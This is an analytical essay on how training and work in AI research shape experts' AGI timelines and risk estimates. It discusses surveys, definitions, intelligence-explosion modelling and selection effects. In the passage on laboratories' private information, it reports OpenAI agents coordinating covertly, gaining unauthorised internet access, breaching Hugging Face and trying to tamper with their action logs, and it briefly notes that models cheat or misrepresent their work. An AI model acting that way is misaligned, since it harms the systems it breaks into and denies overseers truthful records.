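# How exposure to AI research and training shapes beliefs about AGI timelines and risk

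## The estimates in question and the people who make them

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do. Several companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are trying to build it. Nobody has a reliable way to measure how far off it is or how dangerous it would be, so public discussion relies on personal estimates of the year AGI will arrive and the probability that AI ends in disaster for humanity.

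People who work close to the technology often give different estimates from people who do not. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) cites a 2022 exercise in which AI experts gave a median 3% chance that AI would drive humanity extinct by 2100, while superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) gave 0.38%. The experts may know something the superforecasters do not, or the field may attract or produce people inclined to give higher estimates. Judging between these explanations requires attention to what the estimates mean and who makes them.

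### Timelines

A timeline is a person's estimate of when AGI will arrive. People usually quote a single year, but their belief is a spread of probability over many years. The quoted year is normally the median, the year by which the person thinks AGI is as likely as not to have arrived.

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. To capture the spread of each respondent's forecast, it asks for three pairs of a year and a probability. Half of the respondents are given the probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and fill in the years. The other half are given dates, typically 10, 20 and 40 or 50 years ahead, and fill in the probabilities.

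Maria, an invented respondent, is a doctoral student who answers in December 2026. She gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving within 3 years, 50% within 10 and 90% within 23. A newspaper would report her timeline as 2036. An analyst then fits a smooth curve to her three answers, usually a gamma distribution, a standard family of curves for waiting times. For Maria, a curve on which the chance of arrival within *t* years is 1 − (1 + *t*/6)e^(−*t*/6) passes within about one percentage point of all three. It also gives figures she never stated. The chance of arrival in the next five years is roughly 20%, and the single most likely date is the end of 2032, four years before her median, because the curve has a long tail to the right. Maria also leaves about a 10% chance that AGI arrives after 2049, so a reader who takes "2036" to mean that she expects it in or near that year has misunderstood her.

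For a group figure, AI Impacts averages all respondents' curves and reports the year in which the average curve crosses 50%. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both fitting the curves and averaging them involve judgement calls. The form of the question matters even more. In the 2023 survey, respondents who were given probabilities and asked for dates put a 50% chance of human-level AI 17 years away, while those who were given dates and asked for probabilities put it 34 years away. Grace and colleagues combine the two halves of the sample, so the published year falls between two figures that differ because of how the question was asked.

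### Risk estimates

A risk estimate, informally called "p(doom)", is the probability a person gives to AI causing human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human control. People often state the number without saying which outcome they mean, what would cause it, by when, or on what assumptions, which leaves its meaning unclear.

Suppose Maria says 10%. She may mean the chance that AI ever causes such a catastrophe, with 7 percentage points from systems that people cannot control and 3 from people who use AI as a weapon. If asked only about loss of control, she should say 7%. The answer also depends on what the question assumes. Someone who thinks AGI has a 50% chance of ever arriving, and a 20% chance of ending in catastrophe if it does, can truthfully report a risk from AGI of 20% if the question assumes that AGI arrives, or 10% if it doesn't.

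Survey respondents do not apply these distinctions consistently. In AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), researchers randomly received one of three wordings. The broadest, about "future AI advances" causing extinction or similar disempowerment, drew a median of 5%. A wording restricted to human inability to control AI drew 10%, although it covers only part of the broad wording and so should have drawn a lower number. Adding "within the next 100 years" to the broad wording left the median at 5%. The answers seem to reflect rough impressions of how serious the risk is more than calculated odds.

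The estimates also vary widely. The mean answer to the broad wording was 16.2%, more than three times the median, because a minority gave very high numbers. The latest round of the survey went out in December 2024, and its results appeared in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on that round, gives a median of 10% for the same question. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* notes that a quarter of the researchers in that round answered 1% or less and another quarter answered 25% or more.

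Individual estimates also differ in the outcome and deadline they cover. In September 2026, the head of a safety research team at Anthropic said publicly that the chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade was above 10%, according to a Bloomberg article reprinted by the Greek site Insider.gr. This estimate is a good deal more pessimistic than the survey median, even though the number is similar, because it covers a narrower outcome and a much nearer deadline.

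### AGI, HLMI and full automation of labour

AGI has no agreed definition. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for the research organisation RAND, collects eight definitions of AGI and related concepts. One requires AI to do most economically valuable work at human level, and another requires it to change society as much as the Industrial Revolution did. When the definition is loose enough, some researchers say AGI already exists. In an October 2026 survey of 103 AI researchers, 22.3% gave that answer, according to Playtech's Romanian report *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. The organisers had defined AGI as a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks, including unfamiliar ones, at least as well as a well-trained person.

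The AI Impacts surveys ask about two targets other than AGI, using definitions from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reported the first round. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) exists "when unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Full automation of labour is the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Both questions tell respondents to ignore work for which being human is itself an advantage, such as jury service, and to consider what is feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it. Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom had already used the term HLMI in a survey of 2012 and 2013, but with a lower bar. According to Sarma and colleagues, machines had to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person.

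On paper the two are nearly the same event. An occupation is a bundle of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every job. Researchers nevertheless put them more than half a century apart:

| Target | What has to be true | Year of even odds | Who answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | 2042 | AI researchers, December 2024 (Portfolio) |
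| Full automation of labour | Machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply | 2098 | AI researchers, December 2024 (Portfolio) |

Grace and colleagues found a similar gap in 2023 (2047 against 2116) and say they do not know what causes it. Only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption. The question on full automation came after several others about particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, and thinking through concrete cases may lead people to give later dates. In an earlier version of the paper, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) add that respondents may picture physical work when they read "occupation" but not "task", or may estimate when automation will be adopted rather than when it will be feasible, despite the instruction. Even Sarma and colleagues describe full automation of labour as requiring economic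 deployment, which the question's wording rules out.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI differently, as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and costs no more than five times as much as the human labour. Its experts gave a median of 2050, eight years later than the HLMI date, even though a machine could meet this definition without being able to do physical work such as wiring a house. The institute asked them to assume that most of its panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and to estimate, on that assumption, the year when this would happen. The median expert thought the assumption 80% likely. Someone with exactly those views would therefore put the overall probability at 50% only once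 the conditional probability reached 62.5% (0.5 divided by 0.8), somewhere between 2050 and 2065.

Even forecasts that use the same label may not be comparable. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* gives a median of 2030 for "HLMI", but it defines the term as AI that beats humans at every *cognitive* task, and its forecasters chose to take an online survey. The twelve-year gap between 2030 and 2042 therefore doesn't show how much the two groups disagree.

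People in different professions also tend to forecast different events. Computer scientists usually mean the point when a capable system first exists, perhaps inside the company that built it, while economists usually mean the later point when its effects appear in productivity or employment. Sarma and colleagues observe that a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 may both be right. They also find that definitions explain only some of the disagreement, and that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

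### Five kinds of exposure

Exposure means contact with AI research, from an evening reading a paper to a whole career. What people encounter also varies widely.

Reading papers is the lightest form of exposure. Readers see finished results, such as a new method, a chart of scores, or a demonstration that a model can do something it could not do last year. Most of the failed attempts behind those results are never published. Readers choose papers themselves or rely on recommendations from colleagues and social media, and they can change their minds without affecting their income or standing.

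A doctorate is slower and narrower. Over three to six years, the student works under an adviser who helps pick the problem, often pays the student from a grant, and later writes the recommendation letters on which jobs depend. The student spends much of the week on experiments, many of which fail. For example, a training run collapses, or an improvement disappears when the student repeats the run with a different random starting point. Anonymous reviewers for a conference such as NeurIPS or ICML decide whether to accept the resulting paper. The student learns one small part of the field in great detail and also picks up which questions respected people treat as serious.

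Those who take university posts run a group of such students, apply for grants, teach, and review other people's papers. They are largely free to choose what they study and what they say in public. They usually have far less computing power than the companies, and mostly get the strongest commercial models when everyone else does.

Staff at frontier laboratories, the companies that build the most capable general models, can use models before release. They see internal test results that the company may never publish, and can watch a skill improve from one training run to the next. They also sign confidentiality agreements, often hold shares in the company, and work with colleagues who are building the same product.

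AI safety fellowships are the newest of the five. Fellows spend some weeks or months on an AI safety research project, working under a mentor and alongside other fellows. The AI Impacts surveys define AI safety research as work aimed mainly at reducing the risks of AI systems rather than making them more capable. Fellows commonly read and debate the arguments that advanced AI could escape human control, which a doctoral student in computer vision, for example, might never have to consider.

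Many people pass through several of these settings, and surveys often group the settings together. AI Impacts invites everyone it can reach who has recently published in six leading venues, so a second-year student, a professor and a laboratory engineer may all count as "AI researchers". The survey excludes people who only read papers. Portfolio reports that laboratory staff are probably underrepresented because their companies publish less and less in those venues.

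### Why an exposed group might differ

Suppose a survey finds that people with Maria's training give earlier dates than people without it. Exposure may have changed their beliefs. In that case, Maria began her doctorate expecting AGI in 2060 and later changed her estimate to 2036. The cause may have been information, such as seeing models solve problems she had thought were years off. It may equally have been socialisation, in which people gradually take on a group's beliefs through training, colleagues, rewards and disapproval. Either cause could produce the same two answers from her.

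The gap in dates may instead reflect who joins the field. On this account, Maria already expected AGI early as an undergraduate and applied for that reason. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* argues that people who are more hopeful about AI progress are more likely to enter the field, and that the most hopeful are more likely to work on AGI in particular. A gap would then appear even if their training taught them nothing about timing. The same page acknowledges that expertise is hard to rule out as a cause of the differences it describes. Departures can have a similar effect if people who stop believing in the field's prospects leave it.

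Different people may also have answered, in which case the gap may exist only in the survey. Who answers depends on who is invited and who replies. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) notes that in one well-known earlier survey, 72 of the 170 respondents came from a conference on AGI, whose attendees might be expected to give early dates. About 15% of the researchers whom AI Impacts contacted in 2023 took part, and 10% in the following round. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, reports that women took part at about two-thirds of the overall rate and expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad. People who had studied as undergraduates in Asia also replied less often, but expected HLMI sooner. Grace judges the net effect on the main results to be small.

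All of these can operate at once, and a single survey cannot separate them. Separating them takes other evidence, such as the same people's answers before and after training, the views of rejected applicants, or replies from researchers who ignored the first invitation.

The mixture of these explanations matters a good deal in deciding whom to believe. The estimates deserve extra weight if people learn things from exposure that outsiders cannot see. If they already held their views before that exposure, agreement among a thousand of them is much weaker evidence than it looks. And if the gap comes from who replied, the groups may not actually differ.

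## The case that closeness to the technology informs

The usual reason for trusting AI researchers about AGI is that they know the technology first-hand. Outsiders judge it from free chatbots, headlines, or demonstrations that companies chose to publish. People who build or test models also see failed attempts, the conditions under which a demonstration works, and how much this year's model improves on last year's. When the two groups disagree, the one with more evidence is more likely to be right.

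People on opposite sides of the debate use this argument. Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* dismisses the fear of runaway AI as unsupported by "any realistic understanding of the technology". In *The Three AI Pills*, the blogger Zvi complains that most people "have no idea what frontier AIs can do for them". Both writers put their opponents' views down to ignorance. People in universities mostly use the argument to support scepticism, saying that outsiders fall for hype, while people in and around the frontier laboratories mostly use it to support alarm, saying that outsiders have not noticed how fast the technology is improving.

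### The sceptical version

Suppose a company announces that its new model fixes 80% of the bugs in a standard collection. A newspaper reader may conclude that the model can do most of a programmer's job. Maria, the doctoral student from the earlier examples, would first ask whether the bugs and their solutions were in the model's training data, and whether a working programmer would accept the fixes. She has seen promising scores, including her own, disappear before.

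Older researchers can also draw on their memory of earlier hype. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, in *AI Perception vs. Reality*, describes repeated cycles of hype since the 1956 workshop that gave AI its name. Several ended in an "AI winter", when funding dried up for the whole field or a branch such as neural networks or robotics. Brooks says that people who have worked in AI for decades now struggle to remain "honest brokers", because many public statements by newcomers are out of line with reality. He cites social scientists who studied what would happen to displaced truck drivers, relying on forecasts of self-driving trucks that did not come true on time. He also borrows a comparison from a 2024 book by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. If English had only the word "vehicle" for bicycles, rockets and nuclear submarines, almost any general statement about vehicles would be false, and the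 public uses "AI" in much the same way.

Brooks's text is a chapter in a report by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025), one of the field's main scientific societies. A panel of 24 experienced researchers wrote the report between summer 2024 and spring 2025, and the society also surveyed the wider community. Of the 475 respondents, 67% gave a university as their main affiliation and 19% gave a corporate research environment. About a fifth were students.

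The survey's best-known result is that 76% of respondents thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI. According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, the panel pointed to systems that plan poorly over long periods, cannot learn continuously and lack humanlike memory for particular events. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who helped organise the report, gave a more technical reason in Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree*. In his view, the large networks behind current models represent concepts inefficiently, so they need vast amounts of data and still end up with gaps, which is why ordinary players can beat Go programs that people had called superhuman.

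This is good evidence that many academic researchers had specific technical doubts in early 2025, but weaker evidence about when AGI will arrive. The question was about a method, so a respondent could answer "very unlikely" and still expect some new method to produce AGI within ten years. The leading laboratories have since changed their methods somewhat, by training models on the models' own successful attempts at mathematics and programming problems. Respondents might disagree about whether that counts as scaling up a current approach.

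The figures are also based on fewer people than they appear to be, because respondents chose which of the report's 17 themes to answer questions on. Live Science reports that 79% of the survey's respondents thought perceptions of AI did not match reality, but according to Brooks's chapter, only 36% of respondents, or about 170 people, answered that set of questions, and he warns that they selected themselves. Press reports likewise give the 76% as a share of all 475 respondents, though the real base was probably smaller.

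Hands-on use can produce the same scepticism in someone who is not a researcher. The podcast host Dwarkesh (2025) spent over a hundred hours trying to get language models to tidy transcripts, pick out clips and help write essays, and says the experience "extended my timelines". He rated the models five out of ten at tasks that should have suited them. His main complaint was that they did not improve with practice. A human editor learns a client's preferences over six months, but a model loses what it picked up by the end of the session. Dwarkesh compares this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and giving the next student written notes. He put even odds on AI that learns on the job as well as a person by 2032, a long timeline only in comparison with those of the people he interviews.

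The AAAI report also warns about experienced researchers' scepticism. Its chapter on ethics and safety, which Russell chaired with Vincent Conitzer, says that five years earlier most AI researchers would have laughed at the idea of guiding a leading system with plain English instructions, such as telling it to answer as a wise and peaceful person would. Developers now do this. The chapter also says that researchers learned from the AI winters to avoid speculating about the future, and that philosophers such as Nick Bostrom did so instead. Some of the caution of senior academics may therefore be a professional habit from a time when it made more sense.

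### A moderate position

A milder view has become prominent among academics as the models have improved. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and call advanced AI a transformative technology. Unlike the laboratories, they expect the pace of social transformation to be limited more by how quickly people and organisations can change than by progress in capabilities. Narayanan and Kapoor made the same argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute in which "normal" includes technologies as important as electricity and the internet.

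Kapoor and colleagues chart opinions by how seriously people take AI's potential and how seriously they take the obstacles to its effects. They place many AI chief executives and some of the industry's fiercest critics among those who take only the potential seriously, because both assume that a sufficiently capable system would overcome the obstacles. The opposite group takes only the obstacles seriously, treating existing institutions as fixed and wanting technology to fit them. In medicine, for example, the first group predicts that superintelligence will quickly cure nearly all diseases, and the second replies that clinical trials take years. Kapoor and colleagues agree about the trials but want to know whether testing could be made faster.

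They also disagree with the laboratories on a technical point. Most tests of whether AI can do AI research use tasks with easily verified results, and they see "a growing chasm" between performance on those tasks and on open-ended ones. In their own first tests, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the research papers that frontier agents wrote. Their argument shares the sceptical version's core claim that impressive scores come from a narrow kind of task, but not its expectation of another AI winter.

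### The alarmed version

Frontier laboratory staff use models before release, so they see how fast the technology is improving sooner than university researchers do. In the alarmed version of the argument, this rate of change matters more than the faults of any one model, and outsiders misjudge it because they are always looking at an old model. Zvi describes people who tried a chatbot once for something trivial and still judge AI by their memories of its failures. He adds that a large percentage of frontier laboratory employees expect AI to surpass people at nearly everything within their natural lifetimes.

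Events in 2026 show that the laboratories have important private information. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) gives several examples. At Anthropic, the share of approved code written by AI rose from a few percent in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. The share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic published the 26% figure in September, so for some months its staff could watch a rapid change that nobody else could measure.

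Some of the private information is about danger. OpenAI set roughly 1,200 internal agents to work on cybersecurity tests, each supposedly isolated from the others. Chan and colleagues recount that the agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, gained internet access without authorisation and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents also tried to tamper with the records of their actions. OpenAI disclosed the incident in July 2026. Anyone who had seen those records before then would have had good reason to raise their risk estimate earlier than the public did.

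Outsiders can judge cases from mathematics more easily, because a proof is either valid or not. Rafizadeh's *What if superintelligence were to make the world a better place?* describes how thousands of coordinated OpenAI agents produced a formal proof on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced in November 2026 that he had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis with the company's model Claude. Staff at each company could know about its result before the announcement, while a university researcher asked for an AGI timeline a few weeks earlier would have had to answer without that knowledge.

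But the advantage has limits. It often lasts only until the company publishes, and in mathematics publication gives outsiders most of what insiders knew. Common Dreams reports that days after Alpöge's announcement, Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, warned that "Superintelligence is arriving". Wang was implicitly responding to a competitor's public result, which any reader of the news could have done. Staff at one laboratory may also know little about another's unreleased models. Both proofs also solved problems with checkable answers, where Kapoor and colleagues already accept that progress is rapid.

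In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Dan Williams (2026) divides each of the usual claims about imminent superintelligence into a part about where AI is going and a part about how fast and how far it will go. Private results are strong evidence about direction, weaker evidence about speed, and very weak evidence about how quickly a new capability would transform an economy.

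### Two changes of mind

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who helped make modern neural networks work, are the best-known researchers to have become alarmed about AI. Both publicly changed their minds in 2023, after decades in the field.

Hinton resigned from Google that spring to speak freely about the dangers of AI. He had long thought computer models were less powerful than the human brain, according to MIT Sloan's account of a conference appearance in May. "I have suddenly switched my views," he said in an interview quoted by Fortune (2023), adding that machines were now very close to human intelligence and would go well beyond it.

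One of Hinton's reasons concerned how digital systems learn. Developers can run many identical copies of a model, let each learn from different material, and then combine what they have learned. In remarks published in another Fortune article (2023), Hinton compared this to 10,000 people who all automatically know whatever any one of them has learned. People have to pass on knowledge by talking and writing, which is far slower. He concluded that chatbots could know so much more than any one person because the copies share what they learn. He already knew in 2023 that neural networks could be copied, since this had long been possible, but he had changed his assessment of what it implied.

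Bengio's views began to change with ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. He had a "visceral" reaction to it, and Time reports that he needed all winter and much of the spring to adjust to how quickly AI might surpass people. In an August 2023 essay, he explained that for most of his career he had given little thought to misuse, because research results "seemed so far from human capabilities". He now thought he had been wrong to ignore it and had also paid too little attention to the possibility of losing control of superhuman systems. He wrote his *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* partly to clarify the arguments for himself, saying that he "would really like to be convinced that we need not worry".

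The cases of Hinton and Bengio support the argument from acquaintance in one respect. Both knew what earlier programs could do, so their surprise shows that the technology had moved faster than well-informed people expected. A casual user's amazement at a chatbot may only reflect unfamiliarity with those earlier programs.

The same surprise also counts against this case. Both men had been as close to neural networks as anyone, and by their own account they had misjudged where the work was leading. Bengio changed his mind because of a chatbot that millions of people were using, and people can follow Hinton's argument about copies without inside knowledge. If familiarity with the research had been enough, they would have reached these conclusions years earlier. They may also have been right before 2023 and overreacted afterwards. The progress of the following three years makes that harder to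 believe about timelines, but it does not settle the question of risk. Hinton has put the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10–20%, and no observation of a current model could confirm that estimate.

### The worry about automated AI research

By September 2026, Hinton and Bengio had co-written a paper with Chan and 19 others, including Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic, university researchers and policy specialists. The paper is about the possibility of an "intelligence explosion," in which AI systems do the work of improving AI and compress years of progress into months or less. Much of the alarm inside the laboratories rests on this possibility.

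The mechanism is a loop in which better models do more of the research, which produces still better models. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI matches expert researchers at a running cost similar to today's, a single company would have enough computing power to run the equivalent of at least millions of such researchers. But good ideas become harder to find as the easy ones run out, so the outcome depends on whether this slows progress more than the additional AI research speeds it up.

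To express this, they let *A* stand for the quality of AI software and *E* for the amount of research labour. Software then improves at the rate

d*A*/d*t* = *A*^(1−β) × *E*^λ

where λ measures how much extra labour helps and β how quickly ideas become harder to find. Once AI does all the research, labour grows in proportion to software quality, so *E* = *kA* for some constant *k*. Substituting this in makes the growth rate of *A* proportional to *A*^(λ−β). Progress therefore accelerates if λ is larger than β or, in their notation, if *r* = λ/β is greater than 1. If *r* is below 1, it fades.

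Earlier work on three areas of AI research gave central estimates of *r* between 1.2 and 1.9. Averaging across the areas gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. Each doubling of software quality then takes about 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, progress becomes ten times faster after nine doublings, or about 17 months.

Chan and colleagues call the evidence preliminary. In two of the three areas, the 90% interval for *r* extends below 1, so the data are compatible with no explosion. The estimates come from a period when computing power was growing fast, which may have made software research look more productive than it was. If the computing power needed for experiments grows in step with that used for the largest training runs, the limited data suggest that software alone could not produce an explosion. Chan and colleagues also acknowledge that current systems sometimes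 disobey instructions, cheat or misrepresent their work.

The paper's most important point about who is better informed is that much of the information needed to estimate *r* properly exists only inside companies. The estimate requires figures on how they divide research spending among staff, experiments and AI labour. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider making companies report such information. People in a few laboratories could therefore be much better placed than anyone else to judge whether an intelligence explosion is likely. Yet the paper relies on rough public estimates, even though two of its authors hold senior positions in such laboratories. Either the companies have not measured these quantities well or the authors could not publish them. Outsiders cannot tell which, so they cannot know how much better informed the insiders are.

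### Why close observers disagree

If closeness to AI informs people's beliefs about it, people close to it should agree more than they do. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio asked how top researchers could disagree so strongly when they were "generally rational colleagues that share humanist values".

People close to the technology may disagree because they are close to different parts of it. A university researcher who studies robotics or reasoning works on problems that AI still handles badly, while an engineer at Anthropic has watched models take over most of the coding in little more than a year. Each may describe their own surroundings accurately but wrongly assume that the rest of the field is the same. Mitchell (2024), in *Debates on the nature of artificial general intelligence*, finds that many AI practitioners also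 have starkly different views of what intelligence is from scientists who study human and animal minds. People who think of intelligence as the ability to solve set problems will expect AGI sooner than people who think of it as what lets an animal cope with an unfamiliar world.

This reply explains a good deal. For example, both sides cite tests in which AI wrote research papers. Chan and colleagues cite an automated system that produced a paper good enough to pass peer review at a conference workshop, though they note that workshops can have laxer standards than the main conference. Kapoor and colleagues cite papers that experts rejected. These results are compatible if AI can now produce passable but not good research. People who have been following the trend will be struck that AI can write research papers at all, while people who review papers for a living will mainly notice that these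 ones are poor.

The view that closeness to the technology informs also explains why people who agree about AI can disagree about its effects. Kapoor and colleagues study how organisations adopt technology, so they have seen how slowly hospitals and regulators change. Staff at AI laboratories have seen their companies change in months, but those companies are unusual because they are full of programmers and have strong commercial reasons to adopt their own product.

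But the reply does not explain why researchers in similar positions often disagree. A large majority of the AAAI respondents, most of whom worked in universities, doubted that scaling would produce AGI. Yet Johnson reports that four academics at UC San Diego, including two professors of data science, argue that AGI has already arrived. Francesca Rossi, who led the AAAI panel, acknowledges in IBM's *Beyond big models* that definitions of AGI differ, but this accounts for only part of the disagreement. Russell thinks current methods have fundamental limits, yet the chapter he co-chaired treats loss of control over machines more capable than people as a serious prospect. The first view would usually go with longer timelines and the second with a high risk estimate, so a researcher who sees the weaknesses of current models can still worry about later ones.

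A difference in access also does not explain why Hinton and Bengio changed their minds. Their positions in the field had hardly changed, and many of their colleagues saw the same chatbot at the same time without coming to the same view.

Some disagreements remain even after people share all their evidence. Dwarkesh's essay drew a reply from one of the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress published in April 2025. The two mostly agreed about what current models could do. But the forecaster gave even odds of AI that learns on the job by the end of 2028, four years before Dwarkesh's date, because he expected AI to speed up AI research once it could program better than any person. That had not happened yet, so they were disagreeing about an assumption about the future, and more time with the models of 2025 would not have settled it.

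Risk estimates depend on such assumptions even more than timelines do. A researcher can measure how often a current model cheats on a test, but estimating risk requires extrapolating to systems that do not exist and to the precautions people would take against them. Only forecasting records can show whether knowing today's models well makes someone better at that kind of extrapolation.

The reporting rules that Chan and colleagues propose would partly test whether university and laboratory researchers disagree mainly because they see different evidence. If so, their timelines should move closer together once both groups have the same figures on automated research. If the gap remains, the cause must be how people interpret the evidence or who chose to work in each place.

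## The case that selection, colleagues and incentives shape belief

The other main explanation for the disagreement is social. People's views about AGI may depend on who joins a group, what their colleagues believe and what their employers reward. Researchers can give honest estimates and even so hold them partly because the people who disagreed have left, or because a different conclusion would make their own work hard to justify.

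Critics usually aim this argument at company staff, who have money at stake, or at AI safety researchers, who can look like members of a movement, but it also applies to sceptical professors.

### Interviews with 25 researchers

The most detailed evidence comes from Field, Douglas and Krueger's *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). In August and September 2025, they interviewed 25 researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each about AI that does AI research. Seven participants worked at frontier laboratories and four had left one. Nine were at universities, including five doctoral students, and the other five worked at other companies or non-profits.

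Twenty of the 25 participants named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, and only two clearly rejected the idea that AI could improve itself. Laboratory researchers mostly saw a clear path to this automation through gradual improvements, while academics more often expected major obstacles that would require a conceptual breakthrough. Former laboratory staff were mixed. Exceptions included a professor who saw no obstacle to automating the work of a doctoral student. Participants also split over "red lines", limits that should trigger a strong response from developers or governments, though almost all favoured making companies more transparent.

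The two workplaces differed in what people felt able to discuss. All the participants from frontier laboratories said that they regularly discussed self-improving AI and that their leaders encouraged this. One was impressed that the leaders raised worries about it themselves. In the universities, one doctoral student doubted that most AI researchers thought about the problem. Another said that people who brought it up risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". A professor said scepticism was part of academic culture, where people who don't criticise an idea seem not to know enough about it.

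Participants gave both main explanations for this divide. A former laboratory researcher put it down to experience, having watched objections to rapid progress fail one after another. Others said "deep believers" tended to leave universities for the laboratories. More sceptical participants pointed out that the companies answer to investors, which gives them a reason to exaggerate.

Field and colleagues invited 182 people, who were not chosen at random, and about 14% took part. They found seven participants by searching for papers with terms such as "intelligence explosion", eight through conference workshops on related subjects, and the other ten through recommendations and through contacts from MATS, a Berkeley programme that trains AI safety researchers and also funded the study. A researcher who had never thought about self-improving AI had little chance of being invited, so the figure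 of 20 in 25 is almost no evidence about the field as a whole.

The analysis also has weaknesses. Field alone identified the themes in the transcripts, so nobody knows whether a second reader would have found the same ones. The AI model Claude sorted participants into categories for the charts. Some of the counts are hard to reconcile. According to the paper's summary, 17 of the 25 participants expected companies to increasingly reserve their most research-capable models for internal use, but the main text reports that only half of the 20 who gave a clear answer expected this. Some of the testimony about universities is second-hand. For example, a laboratory researcher made the remark that academics might lose funding for discussing these ideas. The 25 interviews show that the pressures exist, but they cannot establish how common those pressures are or how much they change anyone's estimate.

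### Who joins and who leaves

Job moves can create a large difference of opinion between workplaces even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose that 40 of 100 university researchers expect AGI within ten years, and that companies hire 20 of those 40 but only 2 of the 60 who do not. Believers then make up 26% of the researchers still in universities and 91% of those in the companies. A student who arrives the following year finds a department where about three-quarters of the staff are doubtful, and may take this as the considered view of experts.

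Expecting AGI soon can itself make a university unattractive. Jacob Hilton, who left OpenAI and now runs the Alignment Research Center, told the news site Transformer for its article *The perils of AI safety's insularity* that someone who expects AGI within two years may see no point in writing papers. In an online discussion, *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode*, Ben Garfinkel, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, recalled that around 2017 people worried about AI had seriously debated whether to encourage doctorates in machine learning, since AGI might arrive before the students graduated. Another participant remembered nobody seriously suggesting this, and a third had heard it but thought it might be more common in California than in Europe. To the extent that people acted on this view, doctoral programmes lost some of the applicants with the shortest timelines before any adviser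 could influence them.

People in the AI safety community often believe AI is dangerous before they begin researching it. Transformer reports that many prominent safety researchers credit their decision to enter the field to the writings of Eliezer Yudkowsky, including his Harry Potter fan fiction. Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the first organisations to work on AI safety. *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed et al., 2024) describes a typical route into the field, using an imagined undergraduate. The student joins a student group, reads Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and follows online forums about the future of AI, then takes a job building language models in order to reduce the danger. Such a person has believed in the danger for several years before learning anything from inside a company, so a high risk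 estimate from them may be correct but did not originate in the job.

When people choose their training because of their views, it can also look as though the training changed those views. One participant in the discussion with Garfinkel suggested that people with a background in machine learning had brought milder opinions into the safety community, and named several of them. Rohin Shah, one of those named, replied that he and others on the list had no such background when they chose their approach. He said they took up machine learning because they already disagreed with MIRI and thought this work would achieve more. The commenter accepted the correction.

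Departures are harder to interpret because people leave for opposite reasons. The remaining staff will be less worried on average if enough worried people leave, as Hinton did, but more convinced if mainly doubters leave. Field and colleagues interviewed only four former laboratory researchers, far too few to show which is more common.

### What advisers, reviewers and funders reward

Advisers and reviewers are hard to persuade with speculation about machines that do not exist. Students who expect that a paper on the subject would be hard to publish can choose another, even if no one forbids it. A lack of funding has also been a deterrent, since American federal agencies have had little interest in supporting research on alignment, the problem of making AI act in accordance with human values.

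But these rewards can change direction quickly. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, told Transformer that safety had become a "super, super hot topic" in universities. Applications to MATS rose about twentyfold in three years. In a 2024 paper, Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe gave practical reasons for academics' move into mechanistic interpretability, which studies the computations inside a neural network. Students needed advisers, funders needed people to fund, and there was free pizza. If academics who once avoided safety research now take it up for such reasons, their growing interest is not a reliable measure of how worried they have become.

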